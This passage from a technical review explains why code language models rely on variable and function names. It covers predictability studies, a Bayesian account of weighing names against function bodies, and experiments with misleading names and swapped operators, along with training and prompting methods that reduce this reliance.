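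They then trained a second model on the same code after replacing every identifier with the word IDENTIFIER and every literal with LITERAL. This model had to predict that a name came next, but not which one. It stopped improving after about 100,000 lines of training code. The first model, which differed only in keeping the names and literals, was still improving after millions of lines.

Names and literals also account for about half of the code's unpredictability, measured in bits per token. On the methods in the test projects, the full model averaged 5.62 bits per token and the simplified one 2.67. In one example, where the code calls a method named `doSubmit`, the simplified model gave a probability of 45.5 per cent (1.1 bits) to an identifier appearing at that point. The full model had to predict the name itself, and gave `doSubmit` a probability of about 1 in 7 million (23 bits). Other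 tokens were much easier to predict. After `task ==`, the full model gave `null` a probability of 86 per cent (0.2 bits).

Allamanis and Sutton compared kinds of names by restoring one kind at a time to the simplified code. Method names added about 0.2 bits per token, type names (such as class names) 0.5, and variable names 0.9. These averages cover all tokens, including punctuation, so a single name adds much more. As the training data grew, the amount added by variable names gradually fell, while the amounts added by method and type names hardly changed. Allamanis and Sutton infer that programmers reuse a small number of variable names very often, in ways that depend on the context.

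More data never removes the problem entirely, because programmers keep inventing names. For every thousand lines, the test projects introduced an average of 56 identifiers that were not in the training set, such as `requiredSnapshotScheduling`.

### Repeating a name and choosing a new one

A name like `requiredSnapshotScheduling` is almost impossible to predict the first time. Once it has appeared, though, it is likely to appear again soon. Tu and colleagues showed in 2014 that Java code has strong local repetition of this kind, and they built a cache model to use it. The model combines two sets of counts, one from the whole training collection and one from the code it has just processed. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu's 2018 preprint gives the formula:

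P(token) = λ · P_global(token | context) + (1 − λ) · P_cache(token | context)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the global counts give the name `retryBudget` a probability of one in a million, which costs 20 bits. In the recent code, however, `retryBudget` followed the same context half of the time, so the cache gives it a probability of 1/2. With λ = 1/2, the combined probability is about 1/4, and the cost falls from 20 bits to 2. (These numbers are invented.)

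Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu found that adding a cache of 5,000 tokens lowered the cross-entropy of code by 1.2 bits per token in Java, 1.4 in C, 1.5 in Haskell, 1.8 in Ruby and 2.0 in Clojure. General English became slightly harder to predict with the cache. United States law was an exception among the English texts. Its cross-entropy fell by about 1.2 bits, perhaps because legal texts repeat exact terms and references much as code repeats names.

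A cache model only copies, without using what a name means. It would work just as well if `retryBudget` were consistently renamed `var7`, because the repetition would remain. Copying therefore helps explain why code is predictable, but it can't by itself explain why a model's answers change when the names do.

To predict a name that has not yet appeared, a model has to associate words with operations. For example, `total` is a better name than `best` for the sum of a list of prices. A model that learns which names suit a piece of code also learns what code to expect after a name. Suppose one loop in five adds values to a variable, but four in five do so when the variable is named `total`. Seeing that name then saves 2 bits in encoding an addition. By Bayes' rule, seeing an addition also makes the name `total` four times as likely.

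Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that separates this association from copying. They swapped variable names within Java methods, so each method kept the same set of names and behaved the same way. They then measured the change with a 6-gram model, which predicts each token from the five before it. When the swapped variables had the same type, such as two whole numbers, the code became about 0.7 bits per token harder to predict. When names could be swapped between variables of different types, the increase was about 1.7 bits. With a cache added to the model, the two increases were larger, at about 0.9 and 2.3 bits.

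The methods still contained just as much repetition, so the loss must come from names appearing in unusual places. A model that uses only five earlier tokens can learn that `i` often comes before `++`, or that a variable called `name` usually holds text, but it cannot work out what a whole function computes. The experiment therefore shows that names are tied to nearby operations and types, a much weaker association than one between a name and a function's purpose.

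### Why programmers write predictably

The computer doesn't require most of this regularity. Nearly all programmers write `i = i + 1` rather than `i = 1 + i`, although both have the same effect. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues explain this by code's two audiences, the machine that executes it and the other programmers who have to read and maintain it. Researchers call this the theory of dual channel constraints.

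People work out what code does more slowly and less reliably than machines. If they were as fast and reliable, programmers could use any correct form of a computation, and equivalent forms would have no reason to differ much in frequency. Research on ordinary language has found that people process predictable wording more easily, and that speakers tend to choose it even when another wording would mean the same. If programmers do likewise, one or a few of the possible forms of a computation should be far more common than the rest.

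To test this, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues rewrote Java expressions without changing their meaning. In 20,829 cases they swapped the two sides of an addition or multiplication. The 6-gram model's surprisal was 0.75 bits per token lower for the programmers' original versions, which makes each token about 1.7 times as probable on average. Reversing comparisons, for example from `a < b` to `b > a`, raised surprisal by about 1.2 bits. Removing unnecessary brackets made no significant difference with the basic 6-gram model, although an LSTM did assign the originals higher probability.

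They also asked 60 people who had passed a short Java test to choose between pairs of equivalent lines. The participants chose the line that the model scored as more predictable 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The majority chose that line in 80 per cent of the questions about reversed comparisons, the highest share for any type of change, but in only 50 per cent of those about added brackets. This is modest support, especially since the researchers picked pairs with particularly large differences in predictability.

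None of these pairs differed in their names, so the survey doesn't show that people prefer predictable names. But the theory still applies directly to names. The bytecode of `largest` shows that Python needs only slot numbers to handle local variables, so descriptive names for them are useful only to people. Programmers who want readers to understand their code have good reason to choose names that readers will recognise.

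Other kinds of writing offer indirect support. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu expected people to repeat themselves more when writing takes effort or when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. As expected, essays by learners of English were about 4 bits per token easier for an LSTM to predict than general English, though still 2 to 2.5 bits harder than Java. One of the two essay collections covered only 20 questions, which would make it more predictable anyway, but the other covered about 1,000 topics and gave similar results. Programmers' messages describing their code changes fitted less well, since they were more like ordinary English than like legal texts or recipes.

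Habit and convenience probably also make code more predictable. Familiar code is easier to write as well as to read, and programmers copy code and use tools that generate it. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues removed typical generated lines from their tests, along with any line that occurred over 100 times, but they could not identify all copied code. Duplicated files also make large collections look more predictable than independently written code.

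### Buggy code and the limits of predictability

If programmers mostly write familiar code, unfamiliar code may be a sign of a mistake. Rahman cites two findings consistent with this. Campbell and colleagues found that n-gram models give code with syntax errors a lower probability than correct code. Ray and colleagues studied more than 8,000 bug fixes in ten Java projects and found that buggy code had higher cross-entropy, which fell after the fix.

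However, unusual code is often correct. In Allamanis and Sutton's tests, one of the least predictable projects was a list of the world's country codes, at 9.88 bits per token. Research software on robotics and machine learning was also hard to predict, because its names came from fields that were rare in the training data. Programmers can use low probability to decide which lines to check first, but not to determine whether a line is wrong.

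High probability is also a poor guide to what code does. In `total_cost`, a line that adds up the prices would be more predictable than the comparison the function actually makes. The n-gram models in these studies could hardly avoid such a mistake, because they use only a few neighbouring tokens and cannot follow a calculation through a function.

A modern language model can use the whole function. In ordinary code, the names and the operations nearly always suggest the same continuation, so learning from either lowers the cross-entropy. The predictability of code therefore explains why a model benefits from learning what names usually mean, but it does not determine whether the model's answer will follow the name or the code when the two disagree.

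## How training teaches a model to trust names over code

When a name and the code disagree, a model's answer depends on how much weight each of them carries. In the following function, the names suggest a search for the largest number, but the body adds the numbers up:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        best = best + n
    return best
```

For the list [3, 8, 5], the function returns 16. A reader who trusted the names would expect 8.

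### Weighing a name against the body

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how the two clues combine. It is simplest to write with odds, which compare the probabilities of two explanations. Here the explanations are that the function returns the maximum and that it returns the sum:

posterior odds = prior odds × evidence from the name × evidence from the body

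The prior odds reflect how common functions that return a maximum are compared with functions that return a sum, and the posterior odds are what a reader should believe after considering both clues. The evidence from each clue is a ratio. For the name, the ratio is how much more often programmers use it for a function that returns a maximum than for one that returns a sum. If they chose `largest` for one in 50 functions that return a maximum and one in 10,000 that return a sum, the ratio would be 200 to 1.

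The body of this function determines whether it returns a sum or a maximum, but a model may misread it, so the strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the model reads code. Suppose a model reads 80 per cent of functions that return a sum as returning a sum, but also reads 4 per cent of those that return a maximum that way. That reading is then evidence for a sum by a ratio of only 20 to 1.

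With these invented numbers and even prior odds, the odds in favour of the maximum are 1 × 200 × 1/20 = 10, or 10 to 1. The name outweighs the body, and the model should conclude, wrongly, that the function returns the maximum. If a better model's reading of the body favours the sum by 10,000 to 1, the odds become 200/10,000, or 50 to 1 in favour of the sum, and the body outweighs the name. The table compares these cases with a fitting name and a neutral one.

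| Name | Evidence from the name | Evidence from the body | Result | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting, such as `total` | 200 to 1 for the sum | 20 to 1 for the sum | 4,000 to 1 for the sum | 99.98% |
| Neutral | none | 20 to 1 for the sum | 20 to 1 for the sum | 95% |
| Misleading | 200 to 1 for the maximum | 20 to 1 for the sum | 10 to 1 for the maximum | 9% |
| Misleading | 200 to 1 for the maximum | 10,000 to 1 for the sum | 50 to 1 for the sum | 98% |

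The weaker model does well with a neutral name and badly with a misleading one. Face/Off's donor test showed a less extreme version of this pattern, in which neutral names barely reduced most models' performance but misleading names reduced it a great deal.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, given what the function does. Among functions that return a sum, for example, a model must read those with misleading names as easily as the rest. Real code and real models probably violate this assumption. The names `largest` and `best` come from the same idea, so counting each as separate evidence at 200 to 1 would give a ratio of 40,000 to 1, which is far too high. A name may also change how a model processes the body. If the model represents `best = best + n` differently from `var1 = var1 + var2`, it may read the body least reliably when the name is wrong.

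*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) applies Bayes' rule directly to a related problem, identifying an unknown program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A language model supplies the prior probabilities of the candidate programs, and the algorithm runs the candidates. One wrong output reduces a candidate's probability to zero, however plausible it looked before. A model that only reads code has no such decisive evidence, so it can hold on to a strong expectation even when the code contradicts it.

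Training pushes language models towards results similar to those from multiplying odds, because cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Nobody has shown that the models multiply odds internally. A model trained on public code should therefore learn to rely on names about as much as their reliability in public code justifies, given how well it can read the rest of the code.

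### Better readers should rely less on names

If this account is right, models should rely less on names as they get better at reading code. In the example, a misleading name outweighs the model's reading of the code unless that reading is stronger than 200 to 1. Reasoning step by step should also help, because a model that writes down 0 + 3 = 3, 3 + 8 = 11 and 11 + 5 = 16 has worked out the answer before it responds, so the name has little influence.

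The evidence for this is mixed. In the donor test, the three stronger models followed misleading names less often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The students in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* also fit the prediction. Le and colleagues grouped them by self-reported experience, and the groups scored as follows at predicting a function's output.

| Programming experience | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
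|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Expert | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Only the "experts", who were still undergraduates, did not lose accuracy when the names were misleading. Their higher score is probably partly chance, since the percentages suggest it is based on just 27 answers.

The models in the same study fit less well. The best of them, the small DeepSeek-R1 model, reasoned step by step but still lost 12 points of accuracy when names were misleading. Most of that loss came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58 to 38 per cent, compared with 70 to 65 in Python. Misleading names also did not consistently make the models more confident in their wrong answers, although the odds formula suggests they would. In a larger set of 50 tasks, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was higher with misleading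 names than with neutral ones in 24 tasks and lower in 26. However, the measure of confidence was crude because it averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a response.

Misplaced trust in names also cannot explain every drop in score after renaming. In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues found that replacing names with look-alike strings, which suggest no behaviour, lowered Qwen3-Coder 480B's score on contest code more than using misleading names did. The model may have mixed up the variables or lost a cue for recalling memorised outputs.

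The prediction that name reliance will shrink holds only if a model's reading of code improves faster than its associations between names and behaviour strengthen. A larger model trained on more code may improve at both. Suppose the evidence from a misleading name grows from 200:1 to 2,000:1, while the evidence from reading the body grows from 20:1 to 100:1. The combined evidence then favours the name by 20:1 instead of 10:1, so the better model is more confident in the wrong answer.

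### Why training rarely corrects the balance

A model could learn to trust a function's body over its name by seeing many functions whose names are wrong, but public code contains few of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names*, searched 430 high-quality Java projects for methods (functions that belong to a class) whose names do not match their bodies. They used the projects' change histories and manual checks by developers to collect 2,443 inconsistent names and 1,296,743 consistent ones, or about one inconsistent name in 530.

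This ratio is only a rough guide to how often names mislead. Searching change histories mostly finds bad names that somebody later corrected, so the true number is probably higher. But Wang and colleagues count a name as inconsistent if it doesn't fully convey what the method does, so names that actually contradict the code must be rarer.

Many of the conflicts that do occur are also mild. *IDEAL* (2021), which describes a tool for checking identifier names, lists typical examples, including a method whose name starts with "get" but which returns nothing, a "set" method that returns a value, and a validation method that neither returns a result nor raises an error. Names like these can confuse programmers, but a "get" method that returns nothing may still fetch something and store it elsewhere. Such names are much less misleading than `largest` would be for a function that computes a sum.

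Such conflicts contribute little to training. Suppose one name in 500 is wrong. A model that cannot read function bodies does best by assigning a probability of 499/500 to the behaviour the name suggests. Its loss is then about 9 bits when the name is wrong and 0.003 bits when it is right, an average of 0.02 bits per function. If the function has 100 tokens at 1 bit each, handling every conflict perfectly would lower the total loss by about 0.02 per cent, less than almost any other improvement in prediction would.

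Training still rewards reading code, because names rarely determine the next operator, argument or line. A model therefore gets a lot of practice in following code, but very little in choosing between the code and a name that contradicts it. The order of a program also encourages reliance on names. A function's name normally comes before its body, so it is often the best clue the model has when predicting the body's first lines.

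Shen and colleagues explain their Face/Off results similarly, suggesting that models give names a large weight because names were so useful in training. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiments measured only the models' outputs. Training on renamed code is a more direct test because it supplies the missing conflicts between names and code.

### Names as a shortcut

The general term for this problem is shortcut learning. A model learns to rely on a feature that works well on ordinary data, then fails when that feature stops being reliable. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. They also cite related observations from education, linguistics and comparative psychology, and suggest that all learning systems, including animals, may take shortcuts.

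A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass ordinary tests, because the shortcut works as well on the test data as on the training data. Shen and colleagues use misleading names to make the shortcut fail in code. They compare their method to research on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which researchers built sentence pairs for which simple rules of thumb about words and grammar give the wrong answer.

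Unlike the most arbitrary shortcuts, names are related to what the code does, because programmers choose them for that reason. A name is still a less reliable guide to the result than the function body, because a programmer can choose a bad name, while the body always determines what the function computes.

### Swapping Python's built-in functions

The best-known early experiment on such conflicts changed what familiar names mean. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the fact that Python allows a program to redefine its built-in functions. One of their examples begins like this:

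```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Normally, `len` measures length and `print` displays something. The first line swaps the two names, so the correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from 559 public repositories. Each function had a description and used at least two built-in functions. For each function, they gave a model the swap, the first line and the description. They then compared the probability it assigned to the original body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it assigned to the same body with the two names exchanged, which was correct.

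They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex and GPT-3.5 models, Salesforce's CodeGen, Meta's OPT and Google's FLAN-T5, ranging from 80 million to 175 billion parameters. Every model preferred the wrong body in every case. In three families, larger models tended to prefer it more strongly. The correlation between the logarithms of model size and error was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for both OPT and InstructGPT, where 1 is a perfect straight-line increase. Each of these families had only four to six models.

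The models with more training on code showed no such trend. The correlations for the two CodeGen families were 0.46 and 0.10, with four models in each. The larger Codex model did better than the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The chat models' probabilities were not available, so these models had to choose between the two complete programs instead. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.1 and Claude 1.3 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Scores so far below chance mean the models could tell the programs apart and systematically picked the one that looked normal.

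In a smaller test with the first GPT-3 models, Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped functions that were not built into Python. The models still preferred the wrong bodies, and larger ones did so more strongly, but the preference was weaker overall. We would expect the weaker preference from the odds formula, since the name of a project's own function has a less fixed meaning than `print`.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models relied on shortcuts instead of understanding Python. The probability test alone doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. A model trained to predict what programmers write should assign a high probability to `print(len(x))`, because hardly anyone swaps these functions, and someone who did might well forget the swap a few lines later. The chat test is better evidence, because the researchers asked the models which program was more likely to be correct.

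These models are all long out of date, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones. The closest later work uses the operators of a small language instead of built-in functions.

### Giving familiar operators new meanings

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2026, first released in 2025), Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues gave models the complete formal rules of C\*, a small language based on C. They then changed the rules in two ways. In one version, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction, `*` meant division and `<` meant "greater than". In the other, the operators and keywords kept their ordinary meanings but were written with letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script.

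If a model struggled only with unfamiliar rules, both versions should be hard. Swapped operators add a conflict, because the old meaning still suggests an answer. The comparison resembles the one between misleading and neutral names. However, operators are not identifiers, and `+` means addition in training data far more consistently than any name chosen by a programmer means one thing.

The main task was to predict the final values of a program's variables. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 162 programs adapted from human-written code, with random strings in place of their descriptive variable names. The programs have a median length of 19 lines. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

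| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 29 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 26 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 model, 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

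The last five are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapped operators were harder than new symbols. Most of the models could match rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, including the swapped rules, so they had no general difficulty with the notation.

Asking Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini to work step by step greatly raised their scores with ordinary rules and new symbols, but not with swapped operators. If a model treats `+` as addition at every step, working carefully only makes it produce the wrong result more reliably. With misleading identifiers, the operators keep their usual meanings, so the same careful work leads to the right answer. The C\* results therefore don't refute the prediction that reasoning reduces misplaced trust, but they limit it to cases where the reasoning steps don't depend on the false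 clue.

Scores varied widely among the reasoning models and also depended on the format of the rules. The table shows results for rules that describe each operation in one larger step. When Thimmaiah and colleagues broke the rules into smaller steps, QwQ's score with swapped operators fell from 71 to 7, while o3-mini's rose from 41 to 63. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98. Changing the rules lowered its score more on much longer, machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, where it scored 69 with ordinary rules, 49 with new symbols and 26 with swapped operators.

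A follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), appears to show the opposite, as new symbols lowered accuracy more than swapped operators did. Four of its five authors also worked on the earlier paper, and it uses the same language and almost all of the same programs, so it is not an independent replication. In its new task, a model must decide whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error, and name the rule behind any error. For each of 491 valid programs, Marinov and colleagues made five faulty versions, each with a different kind of error. They also chose new symbols that a tokenizer treats as single tokens, unlike the earlier ones.

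On the short human-written programs, the median loss was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, again with the larger-step rules.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 79 | 91 |
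| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | 70 | 57 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 model, 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |

New symbols hurt most when the models answered directly. Swapped operators hurt the DeepSeek model and the step-by-step version of Ministral 3 much more than new symbols did, as in the earlier study.

The choice of errors probably explains much of the reversal. Two of the five were a `break` or a `continue` outside a loop. The new symbols replaced these keywords, but the swap did not change them. Nor did it change the remainder operator or the rule against using undeclared variables. Division by zero was the only error that directly involved a swapped operator, and it appeared in one sixth of all the programs. A model that ignored the new meanings entirely would therefore lose only about 17 points, plus any errors from changed conditions or calculations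 elsewhere. The strongest models lost 18 to 22 points, which is about what one would expect if they mostly ignored the swap.

Across the two studies, many models from 2024 and 2025 kept using the familiar meanings of operators even when the prompt gave different ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on short programs, which shows that training on ordinary code does not inevitably cause this behaviour. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

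### When trusting a name is a mistake

One reply to all these experiments is that relying on names is correct inference when names are usually accurate. If only one name in several hundred is wrong, a model that follows names will nearly always be right, and it will make fewer mistakes on ordinary code than a model that distrusts them. Shen and colleagues largely agree. They describe using names as expected and often beneficial, and point out that misleading cues in code also give human programmers false first impressions.

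Research on inconsistent method names shows how distrusting names can produce false alarms. Earlier researchers tested automatic checkers on collections in which half of the names were bad. When Wang and colleagues used more realistic proportions, a far smaller share of the checkers' warnings were correct. Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of bad names and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. If one name in 530 is bad, only about 3 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

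The reply works best when the model cannot see the body, or when the code is too complex for it to read reliably. In the example with odds of 200 to 1 and 20 to 1, the model weighs its evidence correctly but gives the wrong answer because it is weak at reading code. Teaching it to read better would help on all programs. If it were taught to distrust names instead, it would do worse on ordinary ones.

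A model gives a name too much weight if its trust in the name doesn't fall when the code plainly contradicts it. If the model's reading of the code favours the sum by 10,000 to 1 and it still answers "the maximum", it is trusting the name far more than ordinary code justifies. It is also trusting names too much if it relies on them just as heavily after being told they are unreliable, or when several of them clearly clash with the operations around them. A randomly assigned name gives odds of 1 to 1 rather than 200 to 1, so a well-calibrated reader would ignore it.

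By this standard, the C\* experiments give clearer evidence of a fault than most renaming tests. The rules in the prompt explicitly cancelled the usual meaning of `+`, and most models could interpret those rules correctly when asked about them one at a time. A wrong answer about a function with misleading names is harder to interpret, because the model may be poor at reading code, rely too heavily on the name, or both.

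## What happens when the training data or the prompt changes

If models rely on names because names are dependable in their training data, training them on code with less informative names should reduce that reliance. Several groups have trained models this way, mostly to make them more robust, but their results also test this explanation. A second test is to warn the model in the prompt that names may be wrong, which should help if it overrates them only because it lacks that information.

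### Fine-tuning on neutral names

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to summarise functions, using three versions of the same data: original names, neutral names, and an equal mix of the two. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores.

| Model | Names in training data | Tested on original names | Tested on neutral names | Tested on misleading names |
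|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (2020) | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| | Neutral | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 (2021) | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| | Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B (2024) | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| | Neutral | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

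Training on neutral names raised CodeT5's score with misleading names from 11.69 to 14.95 and lowered its score with original names from 22.64 to 20.85. This shrank the gap from 10.95 to 5.90 points, and the gap also roughly halved for the other two models. For all three models, the gain with misleading names was larger than the loss with original names.

The direction of these changes fits the explanation, but names kept some of their influence. A model that ignored names would score the same with neutral and misleading ones, but CodeT5 still scored 4.3 points lower with misleading ones. One likely reason is that all three models had already learned from ordinary code what names usually mean, and neutral names don't contradict those associations. Shen and colleagues did not train on misleading names, because randomly chosen donors give a model no stable pattern to learn. Training on them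 would have been the more direct test, since the models would have seen many wrong names.

Training on the mixed data helped with neutral names as much as training on purely neutral data did, and it lowered scores on original names less, but it raised scores under misleading names by less than 1 point. A model trained on the mix can learn to use descriptive names when they are present and the rest of the code when the names are placeholders. Misleading names look like ordinary descriptive ones, and every descriptive name in the mixed data described its function well.

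### Changing the prompt

Shen and colleagues also tried to help the larger chat models by changing the prompt. In one version, they added renamed examples with correct answers. In another, they warned the model that the names might have changed and asked it to replace them with neutral ones before answering. A third version combined the two.

These prompts hardly changed the summarisation scores for code with its original names, and they raised several of the scores for misleading names. For GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, however, the score for misleading names stayed below the score for neutral names even with the best prompt. Misleading names had originally lowered the two models' scores by 6.0 and 5.4 points, so at least 63 and 74 per cent of those losses remained.

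Much of the remaining loss comes from missing information rather than from trusting wrong names. Replacing a misleading name with a placeholder doesn't restore the information in the original name, so replacing every misleading name would only raise a model to about its score with neutral names. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that score is 15.0, compared with 12.8 for misleading names and 18.8 for the original ones. Its best prompt raised the score to nearly 14.1, a little over half the way from 12.8 to 15.0.

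Asking a model to clean up code can also introduce errors. In their translation test, Wen and colleagues had seven models restore the scrambled programs before translating them. This did not improve the translations for six of the seven, and it lowered the score of GPT-4.1 (2025) from 90.0 to 86.8 per cent. Restoration corrected 69.8 per cent of the translations that the model got wrong because of scrambling, but it introduced errors into 8.4 per cent of the much larger group that the model had translated correctly both before and after scrambling.

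A warning may not be enough for newer models either. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, the small case study of Claude Opus 4.6, the model kept wrong names even when prompted to check them.

### Pretraining on renamed code

If ordinary code teaches name reliance during pretraining, the long initial training, then that is the natural place to change the data.

*DOBF* (Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues, 2021) describes a pretraining task in which a model restores missing names. A program first replaces each class, function and variable name with a numbered placeholder wherever it appears. The model then reads the resulting code and lists the original names. For the neutral version of `largest`, it would have to answer that `func0` was `largest`, `var0` was `numbers`, `var1` was `best` and `var2` was `n`.

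Models like CodeBERT learn from an easier task than DOBF, masked language modelling, which hides about 15 per cent of the tokens at random for the model to fill in. Many of the hidden tokens are brackets or keywords, and if one `best` is hidden, the model can copy it from another line. DOBF hides every `best`, so the model has to infer the name from how the code uses the variable. For example, the trained model called a list `queue` if the code removed items from its front, and `stack` if it removed them from the end.

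A model was trained on 19 GB of Python and 26 GB of Java with about half of the names hidden. It recovered 61.1 per cent of names exactly when only one name in a file was hidden, and 41.8 per cent when all of them were. The other names therefore helped, but the model could often do without them, although it was still given the names of standard functions such as `append`.

Roziere and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for ordinary tasks and compared it with one trained only to predict masked tokens. DOBF raised the share of correct translations from Java to Python from 34.5 to 38.7 per cent, but slightly lowered the share for Python to Java, from 44.8 to 43.5 per cent. In code search, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 30.8 to 38.3. A control model trained to repair deleted and shuffled tokens reached 38.0, so the gain in search was not specific to restoring names. The results show that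 training a model to restore names can make it more useful. They don't show that the model relies less on names, because the tests used code with ordinary names.

In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to models that write code from left to right. They built about 55 million pairs of files in seven programming languages, each made up of an original and a version in which placeholders replaced up to 90 per cent of the names. In about a quarter of the pairs, placeholders also replaced the names of imported libraries. The models learned to convert each version into the other, and they also trained on renamed code by itself.

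The models had between 255 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and each trained on about 272 billion tokens, of which 88 billion were renamed code or pairs. The comparison models trained on the same number of tokens, with more repetitions of the original code in place of the renamed code and pairs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the largest models. ReCode contains HumanEval problems with changes that preserve behaviour, Multipl-E has ordinary problems in several languages, and BigCodeBench tests the use of libraries.

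| Training of the 2.8B model | ReCode, syntax changes | Multipl-E | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 26.2 | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| DOBF task | 29.1 | 20.3 | 13.2 |
| ObscuraCoder | 36.0 | 23.6 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary code, with pairs added afterwards | 26.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 |

ObscuraCoder's score rose by 37 per cent on the altered problems and by 41 per cent on Multipl-E, so training on renamed code did not visibly hurt its performance on ordinary problems here. But it is hard to tell whether the model relied less on names, because simply becoming better at programming would also raise both scores.

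When Paul and colleagues added renamed pairs after ordinary pretraining, the gains were small or absent (last row of the table). They conclude that a model needs to be trained on such code early. However, they added only 8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount in the full method, so the smaller amount may matter as much as the timing.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later training did help. The researchers continued the pretraining of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two related models on code with randomly renamed variables or one of five other rewrites, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The models learned to represent versions of the same function with similar lists of numbers, and different functions with different ones.

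He and colleagues then tested how well the models could find programs that solve the same problem. When they applied all the rewrites that fit each language, CodeBERT's score on Java fell from 77.3 to 51.2. After the extra training, it fell from 82.4 to 59.3. Across four models and four sets of programs, the training recovered a median of 29.6 per cent of the original drop, and scores on unaltered code rose in 15 of 16 cases. Since the tests combined renaming with other changes, they don't show how much of the recovery was related to names.

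### Changing how a model uses names

Giving a model more information about structure can also reduce its reliance on names. GraphCodeBERT uses data flow, which records where each variable's value comes from. In `largest`, the line `best = n` creates a link from `n` to `best`, and renaming both variables leaves that link in place. In the Face/Off search task, misleading names lowered CodeBERT's score by 60 per cent and GraphCodeBERT's by 51 per cent.

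The advantage in search did not extend to summaries, where misleading names roughly halved both models' scores, from 19.5 to 9.8 for CodeBERT and from 20.1 to 9.7 for GraphCodeBERT. Apparently, a model with access to structural information won't necessarily use it when names are misleading. The two models also differ in their pretraining tasks, so data flow may not be the only reason for the difference in search.

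Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, instead reduced how much names affect the final answer. Their method, CREAM, is based on the idea that names can influence a prediction directly, as when a model associates `f` with opening files, or in combination with the rest of the code. CREAM aims to remove only the direct influence.

To do this, it runs the same model on three inputs: the code without its names, the names alone, and the complete code. Each run gives every possible answer a score. In training, the model learns to predict the right answer from the separate inputs as well as from the combined scores. When it is time to answer, CREAM adds the scores but counts only part of the one from the names:

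final score = score without names + score from complete code + (1 − α) × score from names alone

The number α lies between 0 and 1. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a model correctly named a sorting function `sort`, but named it `open` after they renamed the variable `arr` to `f`. The following invented scores show how CREAM could correct such an error.

| Possible answer | Without names | Complete code | Names alone | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 0.6 |
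|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| `open` | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 |

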